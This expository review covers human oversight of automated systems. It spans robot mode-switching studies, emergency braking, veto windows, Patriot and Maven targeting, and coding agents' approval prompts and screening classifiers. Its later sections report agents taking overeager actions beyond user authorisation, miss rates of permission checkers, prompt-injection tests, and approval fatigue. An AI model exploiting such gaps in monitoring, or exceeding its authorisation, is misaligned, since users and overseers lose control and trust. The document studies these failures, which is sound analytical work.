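In the first experiment, 16 people, mostly students, drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. Sensor noise disrupted the robot's self-driving in one area. In another area, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot was moving. In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through offices and a corridor to find hazard signs and stuffed animals that represented disaster victims, then marked what they found on a floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the robot's laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

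| Who could change the mode | Completion time | Collisions per run | Switches per run | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot: person | 418.5 s | 0.63 | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Simulated robot: controller | 392.3 s | 0.81 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Simulated robot: either | 374.2 s | 0.38 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by the controller | 33.2 |
| Real robot: nobody, manual driving only | 366.3 s | 0.25 | – | 38.9 |
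| Real robot: person | 327.9 s | 0.08 | 9.1 | 25.9 |
| Real robot: either | 349.5 s | 0.08 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by the controller | 29.9 |

In the simulation, mixed initiative was 44 seconds faster than letting only the person switch. But the person-only times came from an experiment the same people had done seven months earlier, so some of the gain is probably due to practice. In the mixed condition, the controller made fewer than one in ten of the switches, and none for four of the 16 people. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the controller also helped by freeing people from worry about the robot. One participant said that even if they neglected the robot completely, "at least it will do something meaningful".

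The comparison between mixed-initiative and controller-only switching is fairer, because people did both in the same experiment and the researchers varied the order. Mixed-initiative switching was significantly faster, by 18 seconds, but workload was slightly higher. People therefore made useful switches that the controller didn't. Neither experiment found a significant difference in collisions.

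With the real robot, however, people who did their own switching were significantly faster than with manual driving alone. When the controller could switch too, they were neither significantly faster than with manual driving nor significantly slower than when only they could switch. The researchers attributed this to conflicts over control. An operator would drive up to a hazard sign to read it while the controller's destination was still the centre of the room. The controller would detect a lack of progress and switch to self-driving, and the operator would switch back.

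Chiou and colleagues didn't count these conflicts, but the number of switches supports their explanation. Each run had six more switches than when only the person could switch, about what we would expect if operators reversed most of the controller's 3.4 switches. Runs in which the controller intervened more often also took longer, which could be because conflicts slowed people down or because slower drivers triggered the controller more often.

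### Adding attention and intention

The controller could measure a lack of progress but not identify its cause. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) gave it two more kinds of information. A webcam tracks the angle of the operator's head to estimate whether they are watching the screen. A program uses the robot's heading and distance from possible destinations to estimate where the operator is trying to go.

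The new version of the controller applies its rules in order of importance, starting with safety. If the operator looks away while driving manually and the robot is moving, the controller switches to self-driving, and it won't return control to an operator who isn't watching. If the operator is watching and seems to be exploring a place of interest, the controller doesn't switch modes. It uses the old rules about speed and error only if none of these rules applies.

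Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site twice, once with each version.

| Average per run | 2019 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that the experimenters noted | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts that the participants reported | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Switches by the controller | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Completion time | 283 s | 272 s |

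The reductions in conflicts, collisions and switches were statistically significant. (The paper reports a p-value of 0.23 for collisions, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02.) Completion time and workload didn't change significantly. Ten people had no collisions with the new version, compared with five with the old one. Participants said their collisions were mainly caused by conflict with the controller, which kept taking over while they were trying to steer through tight spaces.

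The experimenters still counted a conflict about every 57 seconds with the new version, compared with every 29 seconds before. Panagopoulos and colleagues also didn't include a condition in which only the person could switch. Their experiment shows that the controller improved, but not that operators were better off with it than without it.

Another way to reduce conflicts is to require agreement. Panagopoulos and colleagues mention a 2017 system by Owan and colleagues that transfers control only if the other side consents. This prevents the two sides from repeatedly overriding each other, but a controller would have to wait for an answer before helping an absent operator.

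### People differ in how they switch

Letting people decide when to change the level of autonomy assumes that they will decide well. In Chiou's simulation, people who switched often when only they could switch also switched often when the controller could do so too (a correlation of 0.85). How often they switched was unrelated to how well they performed, so much of the switching seems to have been habit.

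Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, looked for a personal trait that might explain such differences. They gave 303 students a questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention at will. Students with low scores said they would want a computer to do 67.5 per cent of a target-detection task, compared with 61.5 per cent for those with high scores.

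The researchers then had 18 low scorers and 18 high scorers distinguish short lines and tones from slightly longer ones, with help from a machine that was right 90 per cent of the time. The students could change the level of automation whenever they liked. Low scorers spent 44 per cent of their time at the highest level, where the machine's answer stood unless they vetoed it within three seconds, compared with 29 per cent for high scorers. High scorers spent more time working without the machine. These differences were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Both groups used the highest level more when they had to judge lines and tones together.

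In a second experiment, 32 other students had to stay at one level. Those at the high level were better at telling targets from non-targets, with an average sensitivity of 2.27, compared with 1.77 for students who answered first and then saw the machine's answer. A student who favoured neither answer would be right about 87 per cent of the time at the first sensitivity and about 81 per cent at the second. Students at the high level would have been right 90 per cent of the time if they had never used their veto.

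Thropp and colleagues report that students generally did better at a fixed level than when they could choose, and conclude that people may want a different level of control from the one they need. Choosing a level takes attention, and some students may have chosen badly. But the comparison is between different people in two separate experiments, so it is only suggestive. The machine was also equally reliable throughout, and a fixed level is likely to do well when nothing happens that would make another level better.

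### Learning when to act alone

A machine can learn over weeks which situations it can handle, instead of switching levels in response to momentary difficulties. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns this from people's approvals and overrides. For each action in each situation, the system can choose one of four levels: a person does the job, the machine asks for approval first, the machine acts while a person watches and can override it, or the machine acts alone.

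The system estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override the action at each level. It then chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the person's help. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a door. Having a person open it costs 6 units of effort, and asking for approval costs 2. If the person refuses, they have to open the door themselves. With a as the chance of approval, asking costs

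2 + 6(1 − a)

If the person approves 90 per cent of the time, asking carries a penalty of 2.6 and is better than calling them to open the door. If they approve 20 per cent of the time, the penalty is 6.8, and the robot should call them at once. If they always approve this door, the robot would do better to open it without asking. But under a rule called gated exploration, it must get a person's permission before trying a level of autonomy that its current limits forbid. Basich and colleagues recommend setting tighter initial limits where a failure would do more harm.

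In one test of the system, a simulated campus robot repeated the same delivery. On the first trip, it asked for approval for 46 per cent of its actions. By trip 25, it was doing half of its actions under supervision. By trip 150, it did 87.5 per cent alone, left the rest to a person and no longer asked for approval. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to find the most efficient level of autonomy for nearly every situation it could still encounter. With random deliveries across the campus, it needed about 375. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle in its lane reached the most efficient level in almost 90 per cent of situations with fewer than 60 pieces of feedback.

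Basich and colleagues prove that, given enough experience of every situation, the system will settle on the most efficient level of autonomy that the person permits. The proof's two main assumptions about the person are that they nearly always give the same answer to the same question and that their pattern of answers does not change over time. The researchers accept that people's answers will change as they get to know a machine, but expect them to become stable eventually. Even consistent answers can look random if the machine can't detect the reason for them. For example, if a robot can open doors that need a push but not doors that need a pull, and can't tell them apart, it will find no pattern in the person's approvals and refusals and will continue to rely on people.

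A more serious problem is that the system learns what people will permit, which isn't necessarily what it can do safely. If a supervisor approves requests without checking them, as many of Manzey's students did with diagnoses, the system will learn that it needs no supervision. Once it acts alone, it gets no more approvals or overrides that could correct the mistake. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* has since proposed, for language models, starting with a pessimistic estimate of the system's accuracy. This helps at the beginning, but it won't reveal that a system has become less reliable since it began acting alone. Careless approval may be common in practice, since users of AI agents often relax their approval settings as they gain experience.

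### Who should hold the right to switch?

The robot experiments support letting the person switch at any time. In the simulation, people were faster when they, and not just the controller, could switch. In the real building, they were faster when they could switch than when they had to drive manually throughout. No experiment here shows convincingly that a machine switches better than a person who is paying attention. The simulation came closest, but practice could explain its result.

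Letting the machine change the level of autonomy is most useful when the person can't. Chiou and colleagues give the examples of a lost radio link and an operator who is suddenly incapacitated, although they tested neither. The 2022 rule about operators who look away begins to address such cases, because it lets the controller act without estimating whether an attentive driver is making a mistake.

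Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would let a machine turn on automation without permission when safety requires an immediate response. In other cases, they recommend that it at first either ask permission or announce that it will turn on automation unless the person objects. These options are levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, applied to the decision to turn on automation instead of to the task itself, and they have the same drawbacks. An announcement works better when the operator is overloaded and may not answer an offer of help. But if the operator is in the middle of a manoeuvre, silence probably means that they are concentrating, and the machine should wait for a clear yes.

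Most of this evidence comes from students and other young volunteers, many of them experienced with video games, who worked for minutes at a time. Hilburn's military controllers are the main exception. Panagopoulos and colleagues call for tests with expert operators, who may know from experience when a robot's self-driving is about to fail and may object more strongly when it takes over. But emergency operators aren't always experts. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, workers with only brief training drove the robots, often for many hours in protective suits. They may have been about as skilled as the students, but six-minute laboratory runs don't reproduce their fatigue.

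## What happens when there is too little time to ask a person?

An operator who takes 20 seconds to notice a stuck robot can still rescue it because the robot stays where it is, but a driver two seconds from a collision doesn't have that long. If the deadline comes sooner than a person can respond, a machine that waits for approval won't act in time. Either the machine has to act alone, or people have to decide earlier.

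### Waiting until the last moment

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't responded. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) approaches a stationary lorry, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice a warning and brake, the car travels another 30 metres before it starts to slow, so the warning must come at least 55 metres from the lorry. These figures are illustrative, as are those for a swerve, which assume the car must move two metres sideways.

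| Distance to the lorry | Time to impact | Latest point for |
|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 2.75 s | Warning a driver who will then brake |
| 25 m | 1.25 s | Full braking |
| 18 m | 0.9 s | A sharp swerve into a free lane |

The car can warn the driver at 55 metres and leave the decision to them for the next 1.5 seconds. At 25 metres, it has to brake or lose the chance to stop in time. Like Friday, the office assistant, the car asks a person first and then takes the decision back, but it does so at the last moment when its own action still works. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft also waits, pulling the aircraft up only when the pilot has almost run out of room to do so.

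Waiting also reduces false activations, because most drivers who are 55 metres behind a stationary lorry are about to brake anyway. Suppose that, without the system's help, one in 1,000 of these approaches would end in a crash, but that the chance rises to one in two if the driver still hasn't braked at 25 metres. If a crash does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary emergency stop, automatic braking is worthwhile when the chance of a crash is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The system should therefore not brake at 55 metres, but should brake at 25 if the driver still hasn't.

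Waiting is less useful against sensor errors, because a shadow that the software mistakes for a solid object may still look solid at 25 metres. Drivers can also still swerve after it is too late to stop by braking, so a car that brakes at 25 metres will sometimes interfere with a driver who was about to swerve. If it waits until 15 metres, it will interfere less often but hit the lorry at roughly 45 km/h. That is still much better than hitting it at 72 km/h, because the car will have lost 60 per cent of its kinetic energy.

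Automatic emergency braking is easier to justify than most automation because the driver has already had a chance to respond and slowing down is usually right. Neither reason applies when a machine has to choose between very different actions or decide whether something is a threat at all.

### A veto that comes too late

The relief truck's ten-second countdown at level 6 is a veto window, a fixed time in which a person can stop the machine from acting. How much control this gives the person depends on how often they can respond in time.

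Suppose a person takes four seconds on average to notice a proposal, with the same chance of noticing at every moment, and then needs five seconds to judge it. The share of proposals they can judge within a window of w seconds is

V(w) = 1 − e^(−(w − 5)/4) when w is greater than 5, and 0 otherwise

If the machine's decision stands whenever the person runs out of time, then

accuracy with a veto = r + V(w) × [(1 − r)c − rf]

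The part of the approval formula in square brackets is the gain from asking. In the relief truck example, the software's reliability (r) was 80 per cent. The operator caught 60 per cent of bad detours (c) and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of good ones (f), so asking could add at most 8 percentage points.

| Veto window | Proposals the person can judge in time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0% | 80.0% |
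| 6 seconds | 22% | 81.8% |
| 10 seconds | 71% | 85.7% |
| 15 seconds | 92% | 87.3% |
| 20 seconds | 98% | 87.8% |

With a five-second window, the system is no more accurate than one that never asks a person, even though a person nominally supervises every decision. The person needs nine seconds on average to respond, but a nine-second window would still be too short 37 per cent of the time, so designers have to allow for slow responses as well as average ones.

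Several proposals can also arrive together. If three arrive at once, each with a ten-second window, this person would have to notice them instantly to judge even two, and the third would go ahead unexamined.

The formula assumes that people who run out of time do nothing. In practice, they may veto a proposal on a vague suspicion, which can be worse than doing nothing. Thropp's students, who had three seconds to object, would have done better if they had never vetoed anything.

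A pause button can help when delay does little harm. The person only has to notice the proposal to press it, and can judge the proposal afterwards. In this example, they would press it within ten seconds 92 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a considered veto. The relief truck could stop at the side of the road while its operator thinks, but a pause would not delay an incoming missile.

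### Asking a driver to take over

Some automated cars signal the driver to take over in situations the car can't handle. *Participants’ Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (Usai, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 people played Tetris while a simulated car drove itself. The car twice sounded a warning for them to take over. The first warning came at a crossing where another vehicle would fail to give way. The second came when a broken-down vehicle was blocking the middle lane of a motorway. The left lane was full of traffic and the right lane was free, so the driver had to stop or move right.

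The researchers divided the drivers among three designs. The first handed over control immediately, whether or not the driver was ready. The second kept control until the driver took over, and carried out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if they didn't. The third added another warning for drivers who hadn't reacted, along with visual cues. On the motorway, these cues included a red wall along the left lane and a green arrow pointing to the right lane.

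| Design | Crashes | Drivers who moved left into traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate handover | 9 of 18 encounters | 0 of 9 |
| Handover when the driver takes over | 7 of 14 | 4 of 7 |
| The same, with an extra warning and visual cues | 5 of 16 | 3 of 8 |

All the drivers reached for the controls and shifted their gaze after the warning, yet 21 of the 48 encounters ended in a crash. The time a driver takes to touch the wheel is therefore a poor measure of the time they need to take over. In eight of the nine crashes where the car handed over control immediately, the driver did not steer and at most braked lightly.

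The third design had the lowest crash rate, but with so few drivers this could easily be due to chance. Three of its eight drivers steered through the red wall into the traffic on the left. Two did so right away, which Usai and colleagues interpret as trading accuracy for speed, but the other driver looked around first.

The researchers accept that the drivers may not have noticed or understood the cues. The display also switched the cues off as soon as the driver took over, so those who took over fastest had the least time to see them. A better design might keep the cues visible until the danger has passed. None of the nine drivers with immediate handover moved left, even though they had no cues. Their car began to slow as soon as it gave up control, which may have given them more time to look.

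In the second study, eight people wearing virtual-reality headsets collected objects in a simulated warehouse, knowing that the researchers were timing them. When they strayed from a marked path, their view pulsed red and an alarm beeped, but nobody had told them what these signals meant. On average, they spent 19.9 seconds off the path before the researchers introduced the signals, 18.6 seconds while the signals were on and 11.8 seconds after the signals were removed.

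Only the fall from 18.6 to 11.8 seconds was statistically significant, and barely. Since everyone did the three rounds in the same order, practice could explain it. The interviews are more informative. Three people recognised the signals as warnings and then kept to the path. One realised the beeping meant they had left the path, but carried on because speed mattered more to them. Another knew something was wrong but couldn't work out what. An urgent signal can make people hurry even when they don't know what to do.

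Usai and colleagues suggest that a machine could compare a person's eye movements with recordings of people who went on to ignore a cue, and give a stronger warning if they match. But a stronger warning also takes time to understand. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes ten seconds to grasp the situation needs 300 metres of notice. If the car can't detect the problem that far ahead, it needs to be able to carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own.

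### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

A safe default is much harder to find in air defence, because both firing and holding fire can kill people. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces how the US Army came to automate its air defence. Gun crews once fired at anything that threatened them. As missiles replaced guns, crews had to choose one weapon for each target and avoid hitting their own side's aircraft, and computers began to help them choose. The Patriot system, which entered service in the early 1980s, built part of this decision-making into the weapon.

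Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode. In the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, crews used it against ballistic missiles in fully automatic mode and monitored it. Hawley and colleagues count these engagements as successes, although analysts have long disputed how many missiles Patriot hit in 1991. They also describe an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in 2003, which they attribute to the system misclassifying objects it was tracking. In March and April that year, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard.

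The case for automatic fire depends on speed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a battery detects a ballistic missile 80 kilometres away, approaching at 2,000 metres per second, and has to destroy it at least 20 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point in 30 seconds. If the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, the crew has 15 seconds to decide. A jet flying at 250 metres per second would take four minutes to cover the same distance, leaving the crew 225 seconds to decide.

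A crew that needs 30 seconds to check a target can't do so for the missile but has plenty of time for the jet. Automatic fire against missiles and required approval for aircraft therefore seem sensible, but this arrangement depends on the software classifying targets correctly. If it labels a friendly jet as a missile, a crew that trusts the label will think it has only seconds and won't use the time it actually has to discover the error.

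Even a very accurate classifier can make this mistake often if friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose there are 1,000 friendly flights for every missile, and the software recognises every missile but mislabels one flight in 1,000. About half of the objects it labels as missiles will be friendly aircraft. The same software would look almost perfect in a test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft.

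Mary Cummings, a human-factors researcher and former US Navy pilot, argued in 2004 against high levels of automation in time-critical settings with many changing constraints, such as military command. She thought that no decision aid could be perfectly reliable in these settings, and that people who take an active part can respond more flexibly to the unexpected. She accepted high automation for rigid tasks in which the system is unlikely to fail.

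Hawley and colleagues describe many of the same dangers but conclude that modern air defence is too fast and complex to run without automation. If a crew has 15 seconds and needs 30, it can't take an active part in each shot, however valuable that would be. Cummings's argument is stronger for the aircraft, where the crew has time and may know about friendly flights that the software has missed. It is also a reason to distrust the automatic mode when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, even if that mode works well against missiles.

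Hawley and colleagues point out that a person can monitor an automatic system effectively only if they know what correct behaviour would look like, which takes considerable expertise. Routine operation doesn't build that expertise, and simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. A crew can also make some judgements before an attack begins, by deciding when to switch on automatic fire, in which area and against which kinds of target.

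### What US policy requires

US policy allows this kind of advance judgement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no minimum time for human review.

The directive classifies a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and rank possible targets and decide when to fire.

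Both kinds must undergo realistic testing, and their displays must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do. Both must also complete an engagement within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. A system that can't do that must stop or get further input from the operator.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The directive exempts several kinds of system from the review, including supervised defences that protect occupied bases, vehicles or ships by attacking equipment, not people. This exemption covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which threats arrive very fast or in very large numbers. These defences must still meet the directive's other requirements,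 including the one about human judgement.

The directive's definition of a supervised system comes close to a rule about veto windows, because it requires that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A system whose stop button nobody could press in time wouldn't meet this definition. But the directive doesn't specify how to measure the time an operator needs, so its effect depends on how realistically the department tests each system.

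### A thousand targets in a day

Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, lets US forces choose targets and plan strikes in a single program. It condenses hours or days of work into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

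On the first day, a US strike hit a school in Minab. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts the death toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren. Accounts of the cause differ:

- Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
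- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The targeting platform itself displayed such alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, listed over-reliance on AI among several causes, along with outdated images and staff cuts, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relates. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

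Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These accounts are partly compatible. A person can make the final decision and still follow a bad recommendation, especially if they see only the outdated record it was based on. In the approval formula, such a reviewer would correct almost none of the machine's errors that come from that record, however long they looked.

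Nobody outside the military knows how long people spent reviewing each target. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says only that officers "supposedly" reviewed every one. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent more or less time than that on each target. Twenty-one people working around the clock could have given every target half an hour, and analysts may have vetted many of the targets before the war. A few people approving long lists could also have spent only seconds on each. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

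Maven's time limit also differed from Patriot's. Patriot has to respond before an incoming missile hits, but the United States chose when to begin its attack and how many targets to strike on the first day. US officials valued the pace because it kept Iran from rebuilding its forces. That is a good reason to hurry when the target is a missile launcher that may soon drive away, but a much weaker one for striking a building without first checking a recent photograph of it.

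## What do AI agents that ask for approval show about speed and control?

Programmers who work with AI agents rarely have to make decisions within seconds, but they may have to make hundreds a day. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code changes files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, the agent originally asked for approval before every file change and command, so users could not start a large task and walk away.

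Users can now choose between four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Waiting | Errors that tend to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The agent stops at every prompt until the user answers | Dangerous actions that the user approves out of habit or doesn't understand |
| Approve a plan | One wait before the work starts | Mistakes in carrying out a sound plan |
| Let a second model screen actions | A short automatic check, and a wait for the user only after repeated blocks | Dangerous actions that the second model allows |
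| Let the agent run | None | Anything the user doesn't notice in time |

The first arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the last is level 7 or higher. Screening doesn't fit the scale well, because a second machine gives the approval that a person gives at level 5.

### What a high approval rate means

Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026).

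These rates alone don't show that people answer prompts carelessly. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 per cent of them. Plans also give people more to object to, since a safe plan may solve the wrong problem. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests after answering many of them.

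Other evidence supports this interpretation. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

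*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review agents' finished code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, so better agents probably don't explain the rise. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

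More attention wouldn't always help, because a prompt may leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. If the command runs a script, the user is approving whatever the script contains.

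### A test with planted commands

To measure how often people notice a dangerous request, someone has to plant one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that the researchers were evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the commands past its automatic classifier, the model that screens actions. The published totals imply this breakdown:

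| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed.

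Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, although people who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason why they missed so many, because they approved about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even near the beginning. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, or failed to understand the commands. They also had less to lose than someone working on their own project.

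The study gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier. Without one, 89 per cent is hard to interpret, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100. An independent test, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), shows why the false-alarm rate matters. Its researchers sent Claude Code's screening requests to a stronger model, which refused to answer any that reached the second stage of screening. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer, so the number of unauthorised actions it missed fell to 1 in 24, but wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

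### How the screening works

Anthropic had published false-alarm figures for an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from early 2026, describes the classifier's two stages. A fast filter first answers only "block" or "allow", and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again and reasons about it at length. The classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project.

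| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared copies of code when the user only asked the agent to tidy up. Adding the second stage removes most false alarms but more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

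In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't influence it. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. The user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm normally means the agent has to try again, without taking any of the user's time.

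As a rough calculation, suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a person takes five seconds to answer a prompt. At the testers' detection rate, people would answer about 7,400 prompts, which would take about ten hours, for each dangerous action they stopped. The classifier would stop one dangerous action for about every 1,100 actions it checked, and would wrongly block four or five harmless ones. The danger rate and response time are invented, and the classifier's rates come from tests of different versions.

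This comparison assumes the user approves nearly everything. Anthropic calls screening "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Independent tests and criticism

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, from April 2026, was the first independent evaluation of Anthropic's screening classifier. It used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. The miss rate was much higher than Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent, largely because the classifier didn't check file edits. The result doesn't apply to ordinary use because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects.

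The November 2026 test found that ambiguity about permission is a problem for other products too. The checker in OpenAI's Codex missed 92 per cent of 84 actions that went beyond the user's authorisation, and Qwen Code's missed 80 per cent of 35. When the request to the checker spelled out what the user had authorised, misses fell to between 20 and 26 per cent for Codex and to 20 per cent for Qwen Code. Wrongly blocked actions also fell, to 3 per cent and 2 per cent respectively. Claude Code's checker improved as well. Using a stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code, so their errors seem to come more from missing information about the user's wishes than from the model's limited ability.

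Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with screening on. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against its latest models with no screening, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection the screening adds.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results, and doubts that any screening could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job. He prefers to keep agents away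 from data and tools that could do harm, an approach that doesn't depend on anyone judging each action correctly.

### Who got the new default, and does it make them faster?

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans used screening unless the user had chosen another default. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API) or the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, still had to switch it on. Anthropic said this would give their administrators time to review the change. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version, 2.1.283, made screening the starting mode on every plan.

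Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted screening, people who use it "ship about 25% more" pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. Screening could plausibly cause an increase, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval prompts can do more while its user is busy or asleep. But these people chose the setting, and Anthropic, which sells the product, benefits when people use it more.

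Self-selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose heavy users ship ten changes a week and light users six, whatever setting they use. If 60 per cent of the people who choose screening are heavy users, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else, the first group will average 8.4 changes and the second 6.7, a gap of 25 per cent. A convincing test would assign the setting at random and also count how many changes people later had to repair or undo, because the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

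Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a similar weakness. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with screening. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and an AI model graded the harm. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often either mode leads to harm in general.

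### From approving to watching

Many people had stopped approving each action long before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code use, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. People also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9 per cent of turns, up from 5 per cent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

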